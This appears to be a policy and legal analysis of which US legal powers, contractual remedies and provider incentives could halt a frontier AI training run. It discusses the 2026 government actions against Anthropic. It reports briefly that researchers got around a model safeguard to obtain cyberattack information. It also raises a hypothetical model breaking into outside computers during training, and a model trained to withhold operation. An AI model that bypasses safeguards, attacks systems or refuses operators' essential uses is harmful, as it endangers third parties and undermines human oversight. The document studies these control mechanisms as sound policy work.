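The Information and then Reuters, which relied on one unnamed person, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with senior officials that week. According to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), Jassy told the officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks. The Wall Street Journal traced the concern to research by Amazon's security team, according to a secondhand summary in *Amazon CEO Sparked Government Crackdown on Anthropic AI Models* (Park, 2026).

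Amazon has not confirmed any of this. A spokesperson said only that governments regularly ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon does not disclose those discussions, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the government acted only after deciding that Anthropic had not done enough to fix the problem. Anthropic acknowledged that users could get around one of its safeguards but said this exposed only limited weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The order and the dispute over the safeguard are therefore well established, but Jassy's part is not. Even if he did warn the officials, they might have acted without his warning.

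If the reports are accurate, Jassy spoke up even though Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic. Earlier that month, Fortune had estimated the stake at $135 billion to $160 billion, so every 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.5 billion. Amazon was also selling Fable 5 on its own cloud.

A provider risks much less by warning officials about a developer than by suspending it, though. Amazon did not have to show that Anthropic had breached its contract, and Anthropic could hardly sue it for answering officials' questions. If the government then acted, it would take most of the blame. Amazon's standard terms might have allowed it to suspend a customer over a security risk to third parties, but there is no sign that it tried to use them against Anthropic.

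Jassy's motives are unclear. Amazon protects many customers from hackers and had good reason to worry about a model that might help hackers, but it also competes with Anthropic. An official who received such a warning would need to test the claim independently, because an executive could have both an honest concern and a commercial reason to raise it.

The episode is weaker evidence about training runs. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it, and they probably could not have tested a model still in training.

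### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied these relationships because they might reduce competition. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It contained no allegation that the companies had broken the law.

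FTC staff found that, besides equity, the agreements gave the investors various rights to share in revenue, to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

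A developer that cannot easily switch cloud providers is easier to stop, because it has fewer places to restart a training run. An investor with technical information might also know which run to stop without having to search for it. But the investor would be using information it received as a partner against the developer, and developers might respond by sharing less.

The FTC's evidence predates Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic and Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Both developers have since added suppliers, which has probably made them less dependent on any one investor.

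Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also examined whether it could review the partnerships as mergers. In 2024, it decided that it could not review Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic. In March 2025, it reached the same decision about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In the United States, the Justice Department proposed in late 2024 forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, as part of a case about Google's search monopoly. It dropped the proposal in March 2025, citing a risk of unintended consequences.

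These authorities were reviewing the partnerships under competition law and did not examine who would stop a dangerous training run. A legal partnership can still give the provider little incentive to suspend the developer in an emergency.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

One remedy is for the provider and the developer to appoint an independent evaluator to decide when the provider must suspend a training run. They could agree in advance on specific events that would require a suspension, such as a model breaking into outside computers during training, and the evaluator would decide whether one had occurred. Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement already provides for outside judgment, for a different purpose. An independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved artificial general intelligence, which would change some of the companies' rights.

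A contract could require the provider to suspend a developer's computing when an outside evaluator reports any of a list of events. This would make it harder for the provider to ignore a danger or to invent one to hurt a rival. However, the provider and the developer would write the list themselves, and both would want to keep it short. The evaluator would also need access to the training run, and the list could miss a danger that nobody had foreseen. A regulator could write the list instead if it had legal authority over the contract.

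A provider could instead give the decision to a small group of its own employees who have no responsibility for sales, investments or its own models. They could act faster than an outside panel because they would already know the provider's systems, but they would be less independent because they would still work for a company that stood to lose billions of dollars. A provider can also have outsiders establish the facts and still make the decision itself, as Microsoft did when it used an outside law firm to review the Israeli military's account.

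Compensating providers for lost fees would lower their thresholds less than making them sell their stakes would. In the worked example, paying the provider the full $0.7 billion would lower its threshold from 8% to 6.6%, while making it sell its stake would lower the threshold to 5%. But a forced sale would deprive the developer of one of its main sources of funding, and a provider with competing models would then be more inclined to suspend the developer without good reason.

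## Existing US legal powers to order a provider to act

A binding order can get a provider to suspend a developer when the provider's financial interests would not, but only if someone has the legal power to issue it. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power of this kind in 2024, and Congress does not appear to have created one since. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up only a voluntary review of new models and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Officials would therefore have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports or supplying the armed forces.

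Each law's usefulness depends on whom the government can order to act, what it has to show, how soon the order becomes binding, whether the order can cover a US company training a model inside the United States, and how the company can challenge it.

### Export controls

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a license before they leave the country. The regulations' legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is permanent, so Congress does not have to renew it (Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018).

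BIS can act quickly through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for certain transactions. The letter binds immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the letter it received in June 2026. Commerce more often uses these letters to stop US companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nothing prevents BIS from sending one to a cloud provider, which would be unlikely to ignore it because a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

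The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a letter without a judge's approval, but it must rely on a specific provision. One provision covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Another, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, covers emerging technologies that government agencies have jointly identified as essential to national security.

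Both provisions control exports, and most domestic computing is not an export. The regulations count as exports both sending an item abroad and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. Chips in an Ohio data center are subject to the regulations, but their owner needs a license only to send them abroad, not to run an American customer's training job on them.

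Lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model remotely is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework for the June letter "facially plausible". He considers model weights the clearest fit because they are the actual technology. A model's answers might also qualify if they contained information needed to develop something already subject to export controls, such as software for cyberattacks. But he doubts that remote use is itself an export.

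Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. A user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, but the regulations do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct its source code. The law firm Mayer Brown adds, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 put remote access to cloud software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

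The skeptics have the better argument about access, but even if Commerce won that argument, it could not use it to stop a training run, because an unreleased model has no outside users. Rozenshtein's point about weights is more relevant, because a letter could bar a developer's foreign employees from the weights of a model in training. The developer might lose some of the people who understand the run best, but its other engineers could continue the run.

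BIS might have a stronger case under its power to regulate Americans' activities, which does not depend on an export. The U.S. Code lets it regulate certain activities of "United States persons, wherever located", if they relate to specific weapons or to foreign military or intelligence services. BIS's regulations treat a service as support for a weapons program if the person providing it knows that it may help the program. For chemical and biological weapons, the restriction applies worldwide, which arguably includes the United States. If BIS had evidence that a tenant was using a training run to design a biological weapon, it could tell the provider to get a license before continuing. This power would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that might one day help a terrorist, because the law is about specific weapons.

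Challenging a letter is difficult because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. A company can apply for a license, or ask a court to find that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June 2026, arguing that BIS had exceeded its powers.

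### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury Department applies this power by publishing lists of people and companies. Every US provider must stop dealing with a listed customer at once, and the customer gets no warning.

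A domestic training run might not meet either condition. The government could argue that foreign spies are likely to steal the weights, which would be a threat from abroad. But if officials fear what the model itself will do, the threat comes from an American company.

The property condition can be met even if no foreigner legally owns the property. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected an American charity's argument that its assets were safe from IEEPA because no foreigner legally owned them. The court looked at who would benefit from the property. The government might make a similar argument based on a developer's foreign investors or a foreign owner of its data center, such as the Singaporean fund GIC at Anthropic's planned sites. However, shareholders do not normally have an interest in a company's individual assets. Almost every large company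 has foreign shareholders, so if owning shares were enough, the condition would exclude almost no large company.

IEEPA also bars the President from restricting "informational materials", a limit that export control law lacks. Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled, but according to the Harvard Law Review, the limit makes IEEPA a weaker basis than export controls for restricting access to a model. A sanctioned company can sue the Treasury. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, but not always on what the statute permits. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorize the President's tariffs.

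Commerce has a narrower power under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019 using IEEPA. The department can prohibit transactions in information technology that comes from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if the technology poses an undue risk. The parties normally have 30 days to respond to a preliminary decision. In June 2024, Commerce used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The ban on new sales took effect a month after the announcement, and the ban on updates about two months after that.

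That is too slow for an emergency, and a model trained by an American company does not come from a foreign adversary. Commerce might find that the cluster contains Chinese network parts and ban their use. But many other clusters probably contain the same parts, so banning them in only one would look like an excuse for stopping its tenant.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The President can use it to make companies fill defense orders before others. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop using a facility for one purpose and use it for another.

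This is probably the closest current law comes to letting the government suspend a domestic training run. Commerce could order a provider to take a cluster away from an American developer and reserve it for defense work, even if no foreign person were involved. Commerce could make the order take effect as soon as it chose.

The developer's best objection would be that Congress wrote the act to obtain what the country needs, not to stop activities it fears. The government could answer that the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model capable of attacking power grids threatens that infrastructure. But Commerce's rules reserve allocation for cases where ordinary priority orders would not secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. They also require Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, which is hard to reconcile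 with an order aimed at one cluster. The government's case would be much stronger if it actually needed the chips.

No court appears to have decided whether the government can use an allocation order this way. A provider could ask a court to block the order, and the developer could probably sue too, since it would lose its cluster.

The penalty for refusing is also small. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In the earlier example, the provider complied only if it expected refusal to cost more than $2.7 billion. Its executives would care about the threat of prison, though, and the government could ask a court to enforce the order.

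The Defense Production Act no longer allows the government to take over a data center, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The President also has no general power to seize property. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a wartime strike without authority from Congress.

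Most of the act is temporary. A spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved its expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The President signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress may well extend the act again, but it let most of the act lapse from October to November 2025.

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The same presumably applies to new allocation orders. A few sections of the act have no expiration date, including one that protects companies from liability for complying with orders. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act for five years. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the bill would also add conditions for using the priority and allocation powers, which could make the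 act less useful for stopping a training run.

The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used this power to require developers to report large training runs. Such a demand could help officials find a dangerous run but would not stop it.

A separate wartime power, section 706 of the Communications Act, might also apply. It lets the President close any "facility or station for wire communication" if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote this in the era of telephones and telegraphs, and the wording does not clearly cover a training cluster, which needs very little contact with the outside world.

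### Defense supply-chain exclusion

Under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department can keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products for spying or sabotage. It can also direct its contractors to exclude the supplier. The department must decide in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. A separate law allows similar exclusions across the federal government, but the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond.

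Cloud providers sell a great deal to the military, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon can use that business to make them drop a developer. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that section 3252 covers only work under defense contracts. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* found no comparable precedent in procurement law that clearly supported the broader ban. When Congress wanted contractors to stop using certain Chinese equipment even in their private business, it passed a law that expressly required this.

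If Anthropic's reading is right, the Pentagon could make Amazon remove a developer's model from a military system but not stop renting the developer a commercial cluster. A contractor that valued its defense business might still go further than the law required. Excluded suppliers can sue, but section 3252 lets the Pentagon restrict review when it withholds its reasons on security grounds.

### Orders from a court

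A court can stop a training run it considers dangerous only if someone brings a case and identifies a law that the developer has broken or is about to break. If a model broke into another company's computers during training, that company could try to sue the developer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows courts to issue injunctions. The company would have to show that the developer itself was at fault, since the act mostly covers intentional or knowing conduct.

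If nothing of the kind had happened, a state might try to sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The state would have to persuade the judge that the training itself, rather than some later use of the model, was the interference.

The fastest order is a temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise occur. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by up to 14 more, so it could suspend a training run for 28 days without the developer's consent. To stop the run for longer, the plaintiff would need a preliminary injunction, which requires notifying the developer and passing a test like the one Parler failed.

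An order against the developer does not automatically bind its cloud provider. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65 extends an injunction to a party's employees and agents, and to others who know of the order and are "in active concert or participation" with them. Courts have disagreed about whether an internet company meets this description by merely continuing its normal service. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that an injunction against people who had posted defamatory statements did not require the website to remove the posts, because the website had done nothing to help them defy the order. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), however, a federal judge in New York held that an injunction against a pirate music site also bound Cloudflare, whose network helped users reach it.

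A cloud provider that knowingly kept a banned training run going would look more like Cloudflare, because the developer could not continue without its machines. A plaintiff with a claim against the provider could avoid arguing over whether the order binds it by suing it as well. The judge could also order the developer to have its provider shut the machines down.

Courts have authorized drastic action at hosting companies before. In 2011, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. A federal court allowed Microsoft to seize the servers controlling it, and US marshals accompanied its staff to hosting companies in seven cities. Unlike Rustock's operators, anonymous criminals who were unlikely to appear in court, a frontier developer would appear with lawyers and experts.

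#### The All Writs Act

A federal court that already has a case can sometimes order an outsider to help under the All Writs Act. This law dates from 1789 and allows orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" a court's jurisdiction. The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court order to record the numbers dialed from two telephones. The company refused to lend it the lines needed to do this discreetly. The Supreme Court held that the company had to help, for three main reasons:

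- The company was not too far removed from the case, because the suspects were using its network.
- Helping would not burden it unreasonably. The work was easy, the FBI would pay for it, and the company regularly used similar devices itself.
- The FBI could not have carried out the surveillance without the company's help.

A cloud provider is at least as close to a training run as the telephone company was to the gambling, and it has the tools to suspend a customer. But lending a telephone line costs almost nothing, whereas suspending a frontier developer could endanger a contract worth billions of dollars a year. The Court also relied on the telephone company's position as a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and cloud providers are not regulated that way. A judge would have good reason to find the provider's help necessary if the developer was defying an order to stop, but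 little reason if it was obeying one.

A court could also refuse the request because Congress has not authorized such an order. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Thirteen days later, another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered granting such powers and had not done so, and that a court should not use the All Writs Act to supply them. The FBI withdrew the California case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court settled the disagreement. A provider could make the Brooklyn judge's argument about AI, since Congress has discussed regulating frontier models without creating a shutdown power.

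The act also does not create grounds for a lawsuit where none exist. A judge can use it to make an existing order effective, but not to create a legal duty to stop training dangerous models.

#### Seizure and forfeiture

In a criminal investigation, a judge can sign a search warrant within hours if prosecutors show probable cause that property is evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. Forfeiture transfers ownership to the government but usually takes much longer. A court can freeze the property in the meantime. Search warrants and forfeiture both require a link to a crime, and training a powerful model is not a federal crime.

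Even if there were a crime, the provider would often own the servers and could defend against civil forfeiture by showing that it did not know about the offense, or did what it reasonably could to stop it once it knew. The government might have more success against the developer's own property, such as its stored data.

The government can leave the machines with the provider. When it prosecuted Megaupload, a file-sharing service, in 2012, investigators copied some of the data on about 1,100 servers that Megaupload rented from Carpathia, a hosting company in Virginia, and left the servers there. Carpathia complained that preserving the data was costing it $9,000 a day. A court that froze a frontier AI cluster would have to decide who paid for the idle machines, which would cost much more.

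### A training run with no foreign customer

A US developer is training an unreleased model in an American provider's US data center. The developer has no foreign customers and has not broken any law. Government experts believe the finished model could help people make biological weapons, and officials want the provider to stop the training run.

Export controls could not stop the training, because nothing is leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security could keep the developer's foreign employees away from the weights, but its power over Americans' activities probably does not apply without evidence of a specific weapons program. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would require a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property, and here there is only the risk of theft and perhaps some foreign shareholders. The Commerce Department's power over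 foreign adversaries' technology does not apply because the model is American. Supply-chain exclusion does not apply either, because it is limited to government purchases and the government is not buying this model.

A court could not order the provider to act either, because there is no violation to stop. The Defense Production Act is the best remaining argument for an order, but opponents could object that it is a supply law, and it may have expired by then. Lawyers would probably dispute an order based on it, which would put the provider in the slow case described earlier.

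The provider might comply even with a legally doubtful order, because it has less to lose from one than the developer does. AWS's standard terms also let it end a contract at a government's mere request. The developer would then have to go to court itself while its machines were off.

Two changes to the facts would help the government. If the model attacked outside computers during training, the victims might obtain a restraining order, and prosecutors could investigate. If the tenant were a Chinese company, the government could act even without an attack. The tenant's rental contract and stored data would be property in which a foreign national had an interest, so if an existing emergency declaration covered the tenant's conduct, the Treasury could add the tenant to its sanctions list, and the provider would have to cut off service the same day. BIS could also restrict the provider's release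 of controlled technology to the tenant.

Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, also directs Commerce to write rules that would let it stop US cloud providers from keeping accounts for particular foreigners. A separate rule from November 2026 restricts foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Congress gave the President these powers to manage dealings with other countries, so a foreign tenant provides the foreign connection that the domestic run lacks.

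| Power | Whom it can address | What the government or plaintiff must show | When it binds | Can it stop the domestic run? | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Any company making a covered transaction | An export with a covered risk, or support for a specific weapons program | On receipt | No, unless BIS finds a weapons program | Suit claiming that BIS exceeded its powers |
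| IEEPA sanctions | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in property | At once | Very doubtful | Suit against the Treasury |
| Foreign-adversary technology rules | Parties to the transaction | Adversary-linked technology and undue risk | Usually after weeks or months | No | Response to Commerce, then a suit |
| Defense Production Act | US companies, including providers | A national defense need | On the date in the order | Arguable while the act is in force | Suit claiming misuse of a supply law |
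| Supply-chain exclusion | Government suppliers and contractors | A supply-chain risk to government systems | At once or after notice | No | Suit, with restricted review |
| Restraining order | The developer, and perhaps its provider | A likely legal violation and imminent irreparable harm | Once the party has notice | Not without a violation | Hearing within 14 days, or 28 if extended |
| All Writs Act order | An outsider such as the provider | An existing case, a close connection, a reasonable burden and necessity | When the judge sets | Only in support of another order | Objection to the judge, then appeal |
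| Seizure or forfeiture | Holders or owners of the property | A link to a crime | Hours for a warrant, much longer for forfeiture | Not without a crime | Motion to return the property, or an innocent-owner defense |

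## The 2026 US actions against Anthropic and its cloud providers' response

In 2026, the US government used two of these powers, supply-chain exclusion and export controls, against Anthropic. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to make every military contractor stop doing business with the company, which could have left Anthropic without its cloud providers. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, which led Amazon to remove the models from its cloud.

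### Hegseth's ban on commercial activity

The February dispute was about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those too, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

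At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The military would keep using Claude for up to six months.

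Taken literally, the ban covered Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell computing to the military, including under a shared contract worth up to $9 billion. "Any commercial activity" would include renting chips to Anthropic, reselling its models and buying its shares, so each company would have had to give up its business with either Anthropic or the military.

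Anthropic would also have had few other providers to rent from, because nearly every company with a large cluster to rent works for the military. SpaceX, which now rents the Colossus machines to Anthropic, is a major military contractor.

A provider that wanted to obey Hegseth's post might have had a contractual right to do so. AWS's standard terms let it end a contract at a government's request, and the post could count as such a request. Anthropic's negotiated contracts may differ from the standard terms.

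Enforcing the literal reading would also have hurt the military, which received Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, through Anthropic's partner platforms. If those partners had stopped all business with Anthropic, the six-month transition would have been very difficult.

### The narrower designation

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower than the post. It relied on section 3252, the law on sensitive military systems described earlier, and barred Anthropic from supplying products or services, as a contractor or subcontractor, for procurements involving national security systems. Amazon would have had to keep Claude out of those systems, but it could have continued renting Anthropic a campus in Indiana.

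The day after Anthropic received the letter, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the ban into contracts. These instructions were broader than the letter but still about military work.

But Hegseth never withdrew his post. At a hearing in March, a government lawyer refused to agree to a court order against the ban on commercial activity and said the department would "take action as needed". The department could also have enforced the ban quietly by giving future contracts to other companies.

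### What the cloud companies said and did

After the Defense Department issued the formal designation, Microsoft, Google and Amazon responded publicly and interpreted it narrowly. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could remain available to customers other than the department. Google said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon said AWS customers could keep using Claude for work not associated with the department.

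No public report shows that any of Anthropic's cloud providers stopped renting computers to it. The court's account of the harm supports this, since the losses it describes were all in sales and it does not mention any supplier that withdrew its machines. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

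The providers had legal and financial reasons to resist. The post had little basis in law, and Amazon and Google owned large stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic's current contract with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, more than the ceiling on the military cloud contract that four companies share. Amazon also sells other services to the government, so this comparison understates what it could have lost. The comparison still suggests that threatening a provider's defense business may not be enough to make it drop a frontier developer.

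The providers waited less than a week for a formal order, and its narrower designation also let them keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers, so they didn't have to choose between the two. Nobody knows what they would have done if Hegseth had started canceling their contracts.

### The California case

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. The department's lawyers argued that the company's attempt to restrict the military's use of its models had made it untrustworthy, and that it could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction against Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation, which she called "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

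The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Lin (2026) still allowed the department to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

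If the providers had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic could have been without their machines for 34 days, more than a third of a 90-day training run, before the injunction took effect. Lin might have acted faster if Anthropic had lost the machines, but a provider that obeys an unlawful order can cause a long delay while the developer waits for a court to rule.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity, but it argued that she should not treat the ban as a real order because Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his powers. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth had told companies to comply at once and could punish those that did not. A provider facing a similar post could therefore ask a court to review it without waiting for a formal document.

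Lin also found that the designation itself was unlawful, for several reasons:

- Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. It is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- The department had not explained why milder measures would not work. The wrong official had also written the risk assessment.
- The government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment.
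- Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, because the government had shown no urgency.

The department's entire rationale was in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the posts. An official who ordered a training run suspended would have a stronger case if the danger were urgent, but would need to record the evidence before acting. Public insults would make the order easier to challenge.

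### The Washington case

The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court and lost.

On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation two to one.

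Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its contractual restrictions by training them into Claude. The department could therefore worry that a defense system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views, and that prompt notice after the exclusion was enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage.

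The two courts also differed on Anthropic's control over its models. Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model running on the military's systems. Anthropic can only supply a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

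National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under the appeals court's reading, a supplier that means no harm can still be a risk if it could deny or limit something the government considers operationally necessary. A cloud provider that reserved the right to suspend a model for safety reasons might arguably fit that description if the military depended on the model. Providers may therefore hesitate to put such terms in their defense contracts.

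On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

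| Government action | Would it stop a provider from renting chips to Anthropic? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Yes, if the provider works for the military | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under section 3252 | No | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under the 2018 act | No | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

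The surviving designation still requires cloud companies to keep Claude out of the defense work it covers, and they may have to certify that they have done so. The designation does not revive the wider ban. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold at both sides' request until the Washington court ruled, so it may now resume.

### The June order and the shutdown

The June order was much narrower than Hegseth's ban. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied within hours. It was the first known US use of export controls of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

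| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| June 12, about 6:50 p.m. | The reported 90 minutes for compliance end |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable 5 by this time |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is due back on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

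The shutdown took up to 4 hours and 39 minutes, which is longer than the reported deadline, although some users may have lost access well before 10 p.m. Customers were without Fable 5 for more than 18 days, and almost all of that time was spent waiting for the government to lift the order.

The government gave its order to Anthropic, which shut down its own services. AWS also removed the models from its cloud, but there is no sign that Commerce told it to. Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

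This made the removal much easier for AWS. It did not have to find contractual grounds for suspension or decide whether the order was lawful, and it had no reason to fear a lawsuit from Anthropic. It also knew exactly which models to remove. None of that would have been true if Anthropic had refused and AWS had received an order to stop one of Anthropic's training runs.

### Why a partial order became a total withdrawal

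Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce had not ordered a general shutdown.

The rule would be hard to apply even with more time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Many people also use Claude through another company. If a US software firm built its product on Bedrock, Amazon would know the firm's billing details, Anthropic might know less, and neither would normally know the nationality of the firm's employees or customers. Because willful violations carried severe penalties, the safe choice was to switch the models off for everyone.

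A cloud provider that could not tell which machines a training run was using might react the same way and suspend the whole account. A limited order would then cause a much larger shutdown than the official who wrote it intended.

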